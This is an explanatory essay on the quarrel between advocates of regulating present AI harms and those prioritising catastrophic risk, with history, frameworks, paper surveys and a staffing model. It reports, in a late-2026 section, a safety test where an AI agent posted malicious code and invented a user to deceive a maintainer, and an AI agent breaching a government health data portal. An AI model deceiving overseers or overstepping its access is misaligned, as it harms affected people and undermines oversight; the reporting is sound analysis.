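# Present harms versus catastrophic risk: rival charges of misdirected AI regulation

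## The two camps and the two kinds of rule

People who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence broadly agree that AI companies should not police themselves, but they disagree about which problems the law should deal with first. Some would start with the harms that AI systems already cause, such as when software screens job applicants or picks suspects out of camera footage. Others would start with the possibility that the most capable systems will kill very large numbers of people or escape human control. Especially since 2023, each group has accused the other of steering regulation towards the wrong problem.

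### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Present harms are harms from AI systems already in use, such as discrimination, wrongful denial of benefits, surveillance, deepfakes and harm to children. For example, police may run a face from a surveillance camera through recognition software that returns the wrong person, and then arrest an innocent person. A student may feed ordinary photographs of a classmate into an image generator and circulate the pornographic results. An essay in Scientific American lists both wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography, along with routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and wage theft through management software.

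Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes death or loss of control on a very large scale. Existential risk is the extreme case, the chance of extinction or permanent ruin. The most discussed example is an AI takeover. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the standard method of training models on human ratings, defined the term in a lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). In his definition, AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions that matter on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen against the US military.

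In a second example, which involves no such intelligence, a government builds AI into its nuclear strike systems and a flawed program behaves unexpectedly. This example comes from *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, in which four AI researchers, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, call the first scenario, extinction by a rogue superintelligence, extremely unlikely but accept that AI could be implicated in millions of deaths.

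The present-harms camp wants regulation to deal first with present harms, and the catastrophic-risk camp wants it to deal first with catastrophic risk. The names describe priorities rather than membership in a group, and many people worry about both. Older writing calls the two sets of issues "near-term" and "long-term". The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) wants to drop both terms and points out in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that "long-term" invites confusion because many experts expect the decisive advances within years. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) add in *Views on AI aren't binary* that "near-term" is no better, because bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future and the word can make people who work on them sound short-sighted.

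### What each kind of rule requires

Use-based rules cover particular uses of AI, such as hiring, lending or policing. Frontier rules apply to models based on their capability or size, regardless of how they are used. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and lawmakers often measure models' size by the computing power used to train them.

If a program ranks job applications for an employer, a typical use-based rule would require the vendor to test whether it marks down women, older people or disabled people, and to document the data behind it. The employer would have to tell applicants that software is ranking them, keep records, and give rejected candidates some way to get a human decision. These duties would apply even if the program were a crude statistical formula running on a laptop. A frontier rule would impose no duties in this case, because such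 a program falls far below any capability threshold.

Suppose a developer builds a frontier model that writes code, answers questions and carries out long tasks on its own. A typical frontier rule would require the developer to test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or evade human supervision. The developer would also have to protect the model's files from theft, publish a plan for managing severe risks, and report serious incidents to a public authority. These duties would apply even if no employer ever used the model to choose staff. A use-based rule, by contrast, would apply only when somebody used the model for a purpose the rule covers.

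Both kinds of rule can apply to one product. If the vendor builds its ranking program on top of the frontier model, the use-based rule covers the program and the frontier rule covers the model underneath. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, contains both kinds of rule.

Neither set of tests would detect the problems the other is designed to find. A developer could show that its model gives no useful help with weapons without learning whether an employer's ranking program penalises women who took time off to raise children, and auditing the ranking program for bias would reveal nothing about weapons. Both camps start from this gap, since a legislature that adopts only one kind of rule leaves the other kind of problem largely unaddressed.

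### How the quarrel began

The open quarrel dates from 2023 and concerned models far weaker than today's, but it grew out of an older division between two research communities. AI ethics deals with the effects of existing technology, including bias, privacy, deepfakes and energy consumption. AI safety, in the sense relevant here, deals mainly with what happens once AI becomes powerful enough to rival humanity for control. Häggström recalls a November 2022 talk by Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who had just taken leave to work on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson said that months earlier he had thought the two terms more or less synonymous, but had since learned that the communities "despise each other".

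Bristow and colleagues trace much of the hostility to a disagreement about probability. Safety researchers generally think that if AI keeps developing, someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. Ethics researchers tend to think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. The two groups also differ in values. Safety researchers lean towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. So two people who agreed on every probability could still disagree about which law to pass first.

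On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale technological risk, brought the division into public view with an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. By early May the letter had more than 27,000 signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Elon Musk. Its demands went beyond frontier rules. It called for new regulators and the tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, but also for watermarks to expose synthetic media and legal liability for harm that AI causes.

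The letter's first footnote cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, widely known as "Stochastic Parrots". Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, objected within days. In a joint reply quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. In the summary of the reply in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, they attribute the harms to the acts of people and corporations and argue that regulation should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

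Mitchell made a more practical objection in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Anyone who drafts a frontier rule has to solve that problem, because the rule needs a threshold. (A use-based rule needs a list of uses, with the corresponding weakness that a harmful use may not be on it.)

These replies disputed the purpose of regulation, not the need for it. In *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023), Data & Society, a research organisation that sided with the "Stochastic Parrots" authors, rejected further self-regulation by the industry and urged government to enact a full range of binding rules to protect people from present harms.

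The dispute sharpened on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both Turing Award winners, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In the same release, the centre called it crucial to address the harms that people around the world were already feeling. That sentence attracted much less notice than the executives' signatures, which led critics to ask what the companies stood to gain.

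In June the editors of the scientific journal *Nature* took the critics' side under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of actual risks, and suggested that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by drawing attention away from the real issues. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who had signed the pause letter, replied in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) that the worse a possible outcome is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In his view, the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the risk with the certainty this standard demands. He argued that responsible regulation has to deal with both present harms and catastrophic risk.

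### The two charges, and a third party

The catastrophic-risk camp argues that rules about bias and everyday uses leave the most powerful models ungoverned, while the present-harms camp argues that rules about frontier models leave people unprotected from harms already happening. People on both sides who make these charges want strong regulation, and each side believes the other has captured it.

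The accusations are less symmetrical in what people have written. Häggström expected to find both communities accusing each other of stealing attention, but found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He is not a neutral observer, since he places himself mostly on the safety side and signed the pause letter, and he relied on his reading and conversations rather than a count. Still, the complaints that Bristow and colleagues collected are consistent with his finding. Ethics researchers complain that the other community has hijacked the conversation, won over officials and diverted funding. Safety researchers complain mostly that their critics dismiss catastrophic risk without sound arguments, and they compare a policy aimed only at algorithmic harms to rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic.

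Different evidence would settle the two camps' claims. The present-harms camp tends to allege that attention to frontier risk comes at the expense of the people it wants to protect, while the catastrophic-risk camp tends to allege that use-based rules, however good, are not enough. Hinton, for example, told an interviewer in 2023 that he considered replacement by more intelligent machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but said in the same sentence that those problems needed urgent attention.

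Both camps also face people who oppose most regulation of either kind. Häggström calls them AI accelerationists and names the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They mainly fear that excessive caution will slow or stop a technology that could greatly benefit humanity.

Every possible pairing of two parties against the third has had advocates. In a public debate in June 2023 on whether AI poses an existential risk, LeCun argued alongside Melanie Mitchell (an AI researcher, not the Margaret Mitchell of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper) against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. Émile Torres, a critic of the safety movement, groups safety researchers with the accelerationists, arguing that both grew out of the same futurist movements and would race towards superintelligence once they thought it safe. Häggström prefers to see ethics and safety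 as natural allies. Who sides with whom depends largely on the question. Many in the present-harms camp side with the accelerationists on whether extinction is a real possibility, but with the catastrophic-risk camp on whether to have binding rules at all.

Transformer's 2024 article *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy*, whose author belongs to the safety community, argues that the opponents of regulation also have more money than either camp. It cites a finding by Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, that industry and trade associations accounted for two-thirds of the meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament held in 2023. It also gives an example of how a company can use the quarrel. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, urged people to look past "speculative future risks" to current problems, while Meta employed about thirty lobbyists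 on AI and opposed regulation.

### Where opinion stands in late 2026

The catastrophic-risk camp has become more urgent. Christiano opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano saw meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's evidence included a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute earlier that year, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a software project, then invented a user of the product to help persuade the human maintainer that the code was acceptable.

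The present-harms camp has not moved towards this view. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of AI companies, describes its staff's recent public comments on its *Press* page. At a *New York Times* round table in October on rules for AI companies, its senior director Kate Brennan tried to turn the conversation from "abstract risk" to "very real harms". In the week of Christiano's lectures, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and pointed to the established methods of risk assessment in other fields. Her objection is partly about method, and someone who took catastrophic risk seriously could accept that part.

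Much of the criticism reflects suspicion of the companies, which grew in September 2026 when the heads of leading AI firms spoke of the dangers of their own products and called for a pause. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, an interview that Goodman (2026) presented on 1 October, Gebru accused the companies of "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour.

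Not everyone fits the division. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a debate among many competing voices rather than two sides. Some organisations have already acted together. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and a parents' group endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), issued in March, as did Pause AI and the institute behind the 2023 pause letter. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that has long campaigned against AI surveillance, took up both causes in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Its director, Evan Greer, wanted Congress to hold AI companies to account for the harm they have already done and to prevent future harm, without letting them write the law.

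## Whether present harms and catastrophic risk are separate categories

Present harms and catastrophic risks are often different problems, as both charges assume, so a law can deal with one and miss the other. But the two can overlap, because "present" describes when a harm happens and "catastrophic" describes how large it is. Some harms fit neither term well, such as job loss that builds up over years. In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue that safety researchers pay too little attention to AI's medium- and long-term effects on work. They cite research in which online job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT's release.

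### Five distinctions in one

People who contrast present harms with catastrophic risks usually combine five questions: when the harm comes, how large it is, how certain it is, who bears it, and whether it arises in the model or in its use. The answers are often correlated, but they don't have to be.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, separated several of these questions while taking apart the older labels "near-term" and "long-term". They found that the labels mixed four dimensions, each of them a spectrum:

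- capabilities, or whether the concern is today's AI systems or much more advanced ones
- impacts, or whether the effects are immediate or lie further in the future
- certainty, or how well anyone understands the problem
- extremity, or whether to give priority to effects that may be especially large.

Prunkl and Whittlestone distinguish when an AI system exists from how long its effects last, because existing systems can have effects that last for generations. For instance, biased algorithms already in use could entrench inequality permanently. They focused most of their own research on these long-term effects of existing systems because few others were studying them.

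They treat who bears the harm as a motive for choosing a topic rather than as a dimension. They do not distinguish between the model and its use, since they were writing about research priorities rather than law. Lawmakers need that distinction because it determines which kind of rule can cover a problem.

Combining the questions leads people to argue past each other. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni rejected the idea that superhuman AI threatens humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the argument Etzioni was criticising, made by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, did not depend on superintelligence being imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem at that time.

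Timing now does little to distinguish the two camps. Christiano warns of an AI takeover within three years, so both camps want laws from the same legislatures in the same few years.

### Four hard cases

In the first case, which is hypothetical but typical, a welfare office uses software that wrongly flags claims from one ethnic group as fraudulent. The second concerns Character.AI, a companion chatbot company that had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

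In the third case, from June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government did not learn of the breach until September. In the fourth case, again imaginary, a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

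| Case | When | How large | How certain | Who bears it | Model or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased benefits system | Now | Severe for a household, limited overall | High, once someone audits it | Claimants, often poor | Use |
| Chatbots linked to deaths of minors | Now | Individual deaths | Deaths certain, cause contested | Children and their families | Both |
| OpenAI agent and Medicare portal | Now | Minor direct effects | Certain | The government, possibly patients | Mainly the model |
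| AI help with a biological weapon | Later, perhaps soon | Up to millions of deaths | Uncertain | Anyone | Both |

The benefits system is a typical case of present harm, and all five answers point towards a use-based rule. The chatbot case is harder to classify because the harm is present, but its cause may lie in how a general-purpose model responds to a distressed teenager. A use-based rule would help only if the legislature had listed companionship alongside hiring and credit.

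The Medicare breach was a present harm from a frontier model, but it also belongs with the loss of control that the catastrophic-risk camp fears, because an AI agent broke into a government system. The data breach was small, and Australia's prime minister called its direct effects minor while calling the incident itself "completely unacceptable". A rule on benefits decisions would not have covered it, because the agent was not deciding anyone's claim. A frontier rule that required reports only of mass-casualty incidents would not have covered it either.

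Chemical weapons are a standard catastrophic risk, but the danger depends on a malicious user as well as a capable model, and the model may not have to be a frontier model. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) cites a 2022 experiment in which Collaborations Pharmaceuticals tested whether AI for drug discovery could help create toxic agents resembling the nerve agent VX. Rules for frontier models would not normally cover such specialised software.

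Some philosophers conclude that the boundary is arbitrary. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI should count as AI safety, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy. They want researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic ones to work together more closely, and want both to have a voice in political debate. This broader definition would remove a bad reason for ignoring a problem, that it belongs to someone else's field, but legislatures would still have to decide what to do first. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to judge each effort on its merits, but that requires weighing a certain, limited harm against an uncertain, enormous one, and the camps disagree about how to do so.

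### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh makes a stronger claim, that present harms could lead to an existential catastrophe. Most writing on existential risk from AI assumes what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, that an abrupt, large-scale event would cause extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, defines existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". The usual scenario has one cause, a superintelligent system with the wrong goal. The system acquires computing power, which makes it better at acquiring more, and the disruption spreads through every connected part of the economy faster than anyone can stop it.

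In the accumulative hypothesis, an existential catastrophe has many causes, none of them existential alone. Different AI systems cause local disruptions, such as a polluted news supply in one place and a wave of unemployment in another. These disruptions make each other worse. Each one leaves institutions less able to recover, until a shock they could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, which results from the accumulation of individually trivial emissions.

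Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and trading algorithms have made markets unstable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it impossible to restore order. Governments are too absorbed in their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

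The idea of a slow existential catastrophe predates Kasirzadeh's work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on the risks of incremental AI development, traces the idea to Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that a "whimper" might take a long time but that near-term choices could make it inevitable. Kasirzadeh's main addition is to start from the harms that AI ethics already studies.

It is hard to tell how much of the collapse in the scenario comes from accumulated social harms, which weakens its support for the argument. A simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents triggers the collapse, and in the background private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. The catastrophic-risk camp already worries about both.

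Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed, but the pandemic is better evidence that a crisis can spread everywhere than that the damage would be permanent. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring and computer simulations, but leaves those simulations to future work and does not estimate where the critical thresholds lie. Kasirzadeh also sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That may be right, but it leaves the probability of both open.

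*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the weaker, more easily defended claim that harms from existing AI may magnify other existential risks, even if they don't cause a catastrophe themselves. For example, a country whose citizens no longer believe official information would probably cope worse with an engineered pandemic.

### What accumulation would mean for regulation

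If accumulative risk is real, testing AI systems one at a time is not enough. Every system could pass its audit while their combined effect on elections, jobs or financial markets worsened. Kasirzadeh proposes two layers of oversight. Sector-specific bodies would share data and watch for disruptions that compound across sectors, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. A central authority would oversee the most advanced AI development, where the concern is a sudden catastrophe.

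Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, develops the financial comparison in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. Over decades of deregulation, banks cut their cash reserves. A bank that ran short could borrow from others, so failures did not prompt stricter rules, and the system looked robust until reserves fell below a tipping point. Some accumulative AI risks may also give no warning, so people should be cautious about expecting a moderate accident to frighten governments into action. After the financial crisis, central banks made more use of stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh thinks regulators need similar ways to measure how vulnerable social systems are to AI, and that these still need much more work.

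Vredenburgh also identifies a problem with the precautionary principle, under which, roughly, a decision-maker should avoid policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. One more AI system adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, so the principle permits it. The same reasoning permits each later system, although the whole series may be dangerous. The principle does not specify whether to judge the single decision or the series. This problem affects frontier rules as much as use-based ones, because each new model may be only slightly more capable than the last.

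Accumulative risk would also give the catastrophic-risk camp its own reason to support some, but not all, use-based rules. Kasirzadeh accepts that some social risks have no existential implications, and builds the 2040 scenario from risks that could weaken whole systems, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic instability. Rules against mass manipulation would fit that argument well. A rule that made hiring software fairer would have to be justified mainly by its benefits to job applicants.

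### Whether "existential" stretches too far

One objection is that if many small harms can add up to an existential catastrophe, almost any social problem becomes an existential risk. The philosopher Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, offers a way to judge how broadly the term should apply. People who study existential risk already include outcomes in which humanity survives, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship. Greaves therefore works with definitions that cover any event roughly as bad as premature extinction. A slow collapse could qualify under these definitions if it were permanent, because they concern the outcome rather than the speed.

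If an existential catastrophe is any event that leads to the loss of most of the future's value, the term also covers remote causes. Greaves imagines helping somebody across a road and thereby, through a chain of accidents, bringing about a totalitarian takeover a century later. Under this definition, helping the pedestrian was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but not necessarily wrong, and notes that a definition could avoid it by requiring the chain of causes to be reasonably predictable. That requirement helps separate present harms from catastrophic risks, because the route from an attack on power grids to social breakdown is fairly short, while nobody can trace a predictable route from a biased benefits system to the end of civilisation.

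The stretched usage could also hurt the people it is meant to help. If a present harm deserved attention only as a step towards extinction, a wrongly refused claimant would lose the argument whenever the link to extinction was weak. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) avoids this by treating accumulative and existential risk separately. It describes harms that build up through repeated everyday use without any single event clearly breaking a rule, including manipulation, loss of privacy and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter its users), and argues that they deserve sustained attention just as existential risks do. This seems the better use of the idea, since regulators could act on accumulating harm without first deciding whether it might end in permanent ruin.

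### How separate the research is

Even if the categories overlap in principle, researchers may treat them as separate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers, 1,775 from AI ethics and 1,780 from AI safety. The ethics papers were the complete proceedings of the field's two main conferences since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they extended an existing collection with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints. They stopped collecting in July 2025. After comparing the vocabulary of the two groups, they listed the risks and remedies that each field studies. One researcher then labelled every paper using both fields' lists, so an ethics paper could be labelled as dealing with a safety problem.

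Despite their quarrel, AI ethics and AI safety researchers study many of the same problems, including misleading benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use and the difficulty of explaining what AI systems do. Their reasons often differ. For example, ethics researchers want explanations that a person can act on after an automated decision, while safety researchers want to monitor and control the model. The most striking overlap is in work on learning human values and preferences and building them into AI systems.

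Other topics appeared almost entirely in one field's papers. Ethics papers covered racial disparity, facial recognition and the lack of any way to contest a decision, while safety papers covered catastrophic risk, collusion between AI agents and methods for monitoring a model's written reasoning.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by how they treat the other field, and defined four modes of engagement. Radical confrontation means trying to discredit the other field, and disengagement means not dealing with it in substance. Compartmentalised coexistence means acknowledging the other field's concerns while pursuing a separate agenda, and critical bridging means working on shared problems while being open about disagreements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna model scored each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

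Disengaged papers made up 95.4% of the total. Among the other 163 papers, 72 showed coexistence, 59 bridging and 32 confrontation. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, which fits Häggström's impression that calls for the other side to step back come mostly from AI ethics. Still, only 26 ethics papers were confrontational. Bridging papers concentrated on values and moral reasoning. None dealt with making models robust against attack, which about a fifth of the disengaged papers addressed.

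The 95.4% figure is easy to misread because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring also includes papers that never mention the other field. A technical paper on image classifiers may have had no reason to mention it. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. When the researchers checked 272 papers by hand, their agreement with the model, corrected for chance, was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores.

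Collaboration patterns support the same conclusion. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's sample may exaggerate the separation, because they assigned every paper to one field from the outset and set aside "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer approach that tries to bring social science into safety research. The sample also leaves out social media and the online forums where much of the safety community debates. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding or lobbying, which they acknowledge may be the main drivers of open confrontation.

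## What it means for a strong regime to be misdirected

The two charges are easiest to compare if one imagines governments that regulate AI seriously. The catastrophic-risk camp worries about a future in which inspectors audit hiring tools, lending software and benefits systems, and vendors who fail pay heavy fines. But no official has the power to examine frontier models, and one of these models helps a small group engineer a virus that kills millions. The present-harms camp worries about a future in which a well-funded national institute tests every frontier model for dangerous abilities, and no such disaster happens. But landlords screen tenants with software that marks down Black applicants, and families who are refused a home have nobody to complain to.

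Both governments have real regulatory power, with laws, money and expert staff. Critics of each would still call its regime misdirected, meaning that, by a stated standard, it applies that power to the wrong problem. More resources wouldn't necessarily help, since the first government might hire more auditors and the second more weapons experts.

The standard matters because results alone can be misleading. A government may choose sensibly and still suffer an unlikely disaster. If the institute runs its tests for decades and no catastrophe occurs, the tests may have prevented one, or there may have been nothing to prevent. Anyone who calls a regime misdirected therefore has to explain what it should have done with the information available at the time.

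### Four separate claims

People who call AI regulation misdirected may be making any of four claims:

- omission, that the rules do not cover a risk
- disproportion, that the effort spent on a risk does not match the expected harm
- displacement, that governing one risk has led a government to do less about another than it otherwise would
- capture, that an interested group steered the choice.

Omission is the easiest to check, because much of the evidence is in the text of the law. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes one tool for this, the MIT AI Governance Map, which analyses how more than 1,000 laws, standards and policies cover different risks. However, older laws may cover a risk without mentioning AI. For example, a landlord who relies on biased software may be breaking an ordinary housing discrimination law. Other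 laws cover a risk on paper, but nobody enforces them.

To show that a risk gets a disproportionate share of effort, a critic needs to estimate both the effort and the harm. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that companies and academics overlook two risks of generative AI, addiction and the loss of skills. One likely reason, it suggests, is that companies give priority to risks that regulation already covers, such as discrimination and hate speech, because breaking the law can bring fines or exclusion from a market. Others are that companies favour work that serves their economic interests, and that harm to users' thinking and mental health is harder to identify than some other threats. If this explanation is right, the neglect could have arisen without anyone campaigning against work on addiction. But a small share of effort is disproportionate only if the harm is large, so counting papers or projects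 is not enough.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that the existential-risk narrative diverts policy attention and funding from present harms to safeguards that nobody can design before the feared system exists. This displacement claim is about cause and effect, so proving it would require some idea of what governments would have done without the narrative. Good evidence might include a budget that moved from one office to another, or legislators saying they had dropped a housing bill to make time for a frontier bill. Showing that officials often talk about extinction would not be enough. Rising attention to present harms would not disprove the claim either, since it might have risen faster without the narrative.

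Showing capture requires evidence of influence. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports from US states, found that industry voices carried disproportionate weight among contributors to the committees, and that the reports largely ignored the option of slowing or refusing the adoption of AI. This is the right kind of evidence, but a critic would also have to show that the committees would have decided differently without industry's contributions, and that the difference served industry's interests. Even then, the policy might be good. For example, weapons testing may be worth having even if a company lobbies for it because its smaller rivals can't afford the tests.

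Each claim also implies a different remedy. A legislature can fix an omission by passing another law and a disproportion by changing a budget. Displacement might require separate budgets, so that one programme can't take staff from the other, while capture calls for changing who advises the government.

### Why omission does not imply displacement

Suppose a state legislature passes a law on hiring software that doesn't mention frontier models. The catastrophic-risk camp can correctly say that the law omits the risk the camp cares about most. To show that the law displaced frontier regulation, the camp would have to show that the legislature would have done more about frontier models if it had never taken up the hiring bill. Perhaps no member had proposed a frontier rule, or the companies would have defeated one anyway. In that case, repealing the hiring law would do nothing to regulate frontier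 models and would leave job applicants worse off.

Displacement can also happen under a law that covers both risks. Suppose one agency enforces the law, and its director moves half of the bias auditors to model testing after an alarming new model appears. The agency then does less about discrimination, even though the law still covers it.

A rule on one risk can even make a rule on the other easier to pass. An agency that already audits hiring software has lawyers, a complaints office and experience demanding documents from technology companies, which would help it enforce a rule on frontier AI. So the order in which a legislature acted on the two risks does not show whether it helped or harmed the cause it left for later.

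The catastrophic-risk camp usually complains of omission, which can be remedied without giving up a use-based rule. Displacement, the present-harms camp's usual complaint, is harder to prove, but if proven it would give that camp a reason to object to frontier rules, or at least to the campaign for them.

### A staffing example

A simple calculation can show how much a disproportionate regime might lose. The numbers are an illustration and do not describe any real agency.

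An agency has 100 staff to divide between two risks, with x1 people working on the first and x2 on the second. The benefit of their work is:

w1√x1 + w2√x2

The weights, w1 and w2, measure how much good the agency can do on each risk. The square roots represent diminishing returns, so the agency has to quadruple its staff on a risk to double the benefit. The first person assigned to a risk adds its full weight, while the hundredth adds about a twentieth of that weight.

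At the best split, moving a person from one risk to the other no longer helps. One more person on the first risk adds roughly w1/(2√x1), and one more on the second adds roughly w2/(2√x2). Setting these equal gives x1/x2 = (w1/w2)², so staff numbers should be proportional to the squares of the weights. If the first risk has three times the weight of the second, it should get nine times the staff, or 90 people to the second's 10.

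Now suppose the two camps hold opposite weights. The first camp weights the risks 3:1, and its rival weights them 1:3.

| Staff on first and second risk | Benefit by the first camp's weights | Share of the first camp's best | Benefit by the rival's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 30.0 | 95% | 10.0 |
| 90 and 10 | 31.6 | 100% | 19.0 |
| 75 and 25 | 31.0 | 98% | 23.7 |
| 50 and 50 | 28.3 | 89% | 28.3 |
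| 10 and 90 | 19.0 | 60% | 31.6 |

Each camp gets 89% of its best possible result from an even split, but only 60% from its rival's favourite split. Both would therefore lose much more from outright defeat than from a compromise. The first camp would also lose little if the agency moved from a 90/10 split to 75/25, so a critic who shows only that the balance is imperfect has not shown that much is at stake.

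The result changes when the weights are more lopsided. If a camp thinks one risk deserves 100 times the weight of the other, an even split still gives it 71% of its best result, but its rival's favourite split gives it only 2%. Some people who expect an AI takeover within years probably hold weights like these, which would help explain their alarm at a regime focused on everyday uses.

The calculation so far assumes that an hour spent on one risk does nothing for the other. If all the work helped with both risks, all 100 people would count towards each, and the benefit would be 3 × 10 + 1 × 10 = 40. That is about a quarter more than the best split achieves by either camp's weights. Both camps therefore have a reason to look for work that helps with both risks before they argue over the split.

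The formula leaves out a lot. It fixes the staff at 100, although a legislature alarmed by one risk may pay for new staff instead of moving existing ones. It treats staff as interchangeable, but a lawyer who investigates housing discrimination can't test whether a model would help someone design a virus. The square roots make small teams look efficient, but ten people may be too few to test a frontier model at all. The formula also ignores legal powers, and no number of staff can inspect a company if the law gives them no right to enter. It adds up benefits without regard to who receives them.

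### Where the weights come from

The example takes the weights as given, but much of the real dispute between the camps is over what the weights should be. A weight depends partly on tractability, meaning how much regulators can reduce the harm, since even an enormous risk deserves few staff if they can do nothing about it. It also depends on five judgements about the harm itself.

The weight an official gives a possible disaster depends partly on its probability and scale. A 1% chance of a disaster that would kill a million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths. If the chance is one in 10,000, the figure falls to 100. Two officials who agree about everything else could therefore differ a hundredfold in the weight they give to the same disaster.

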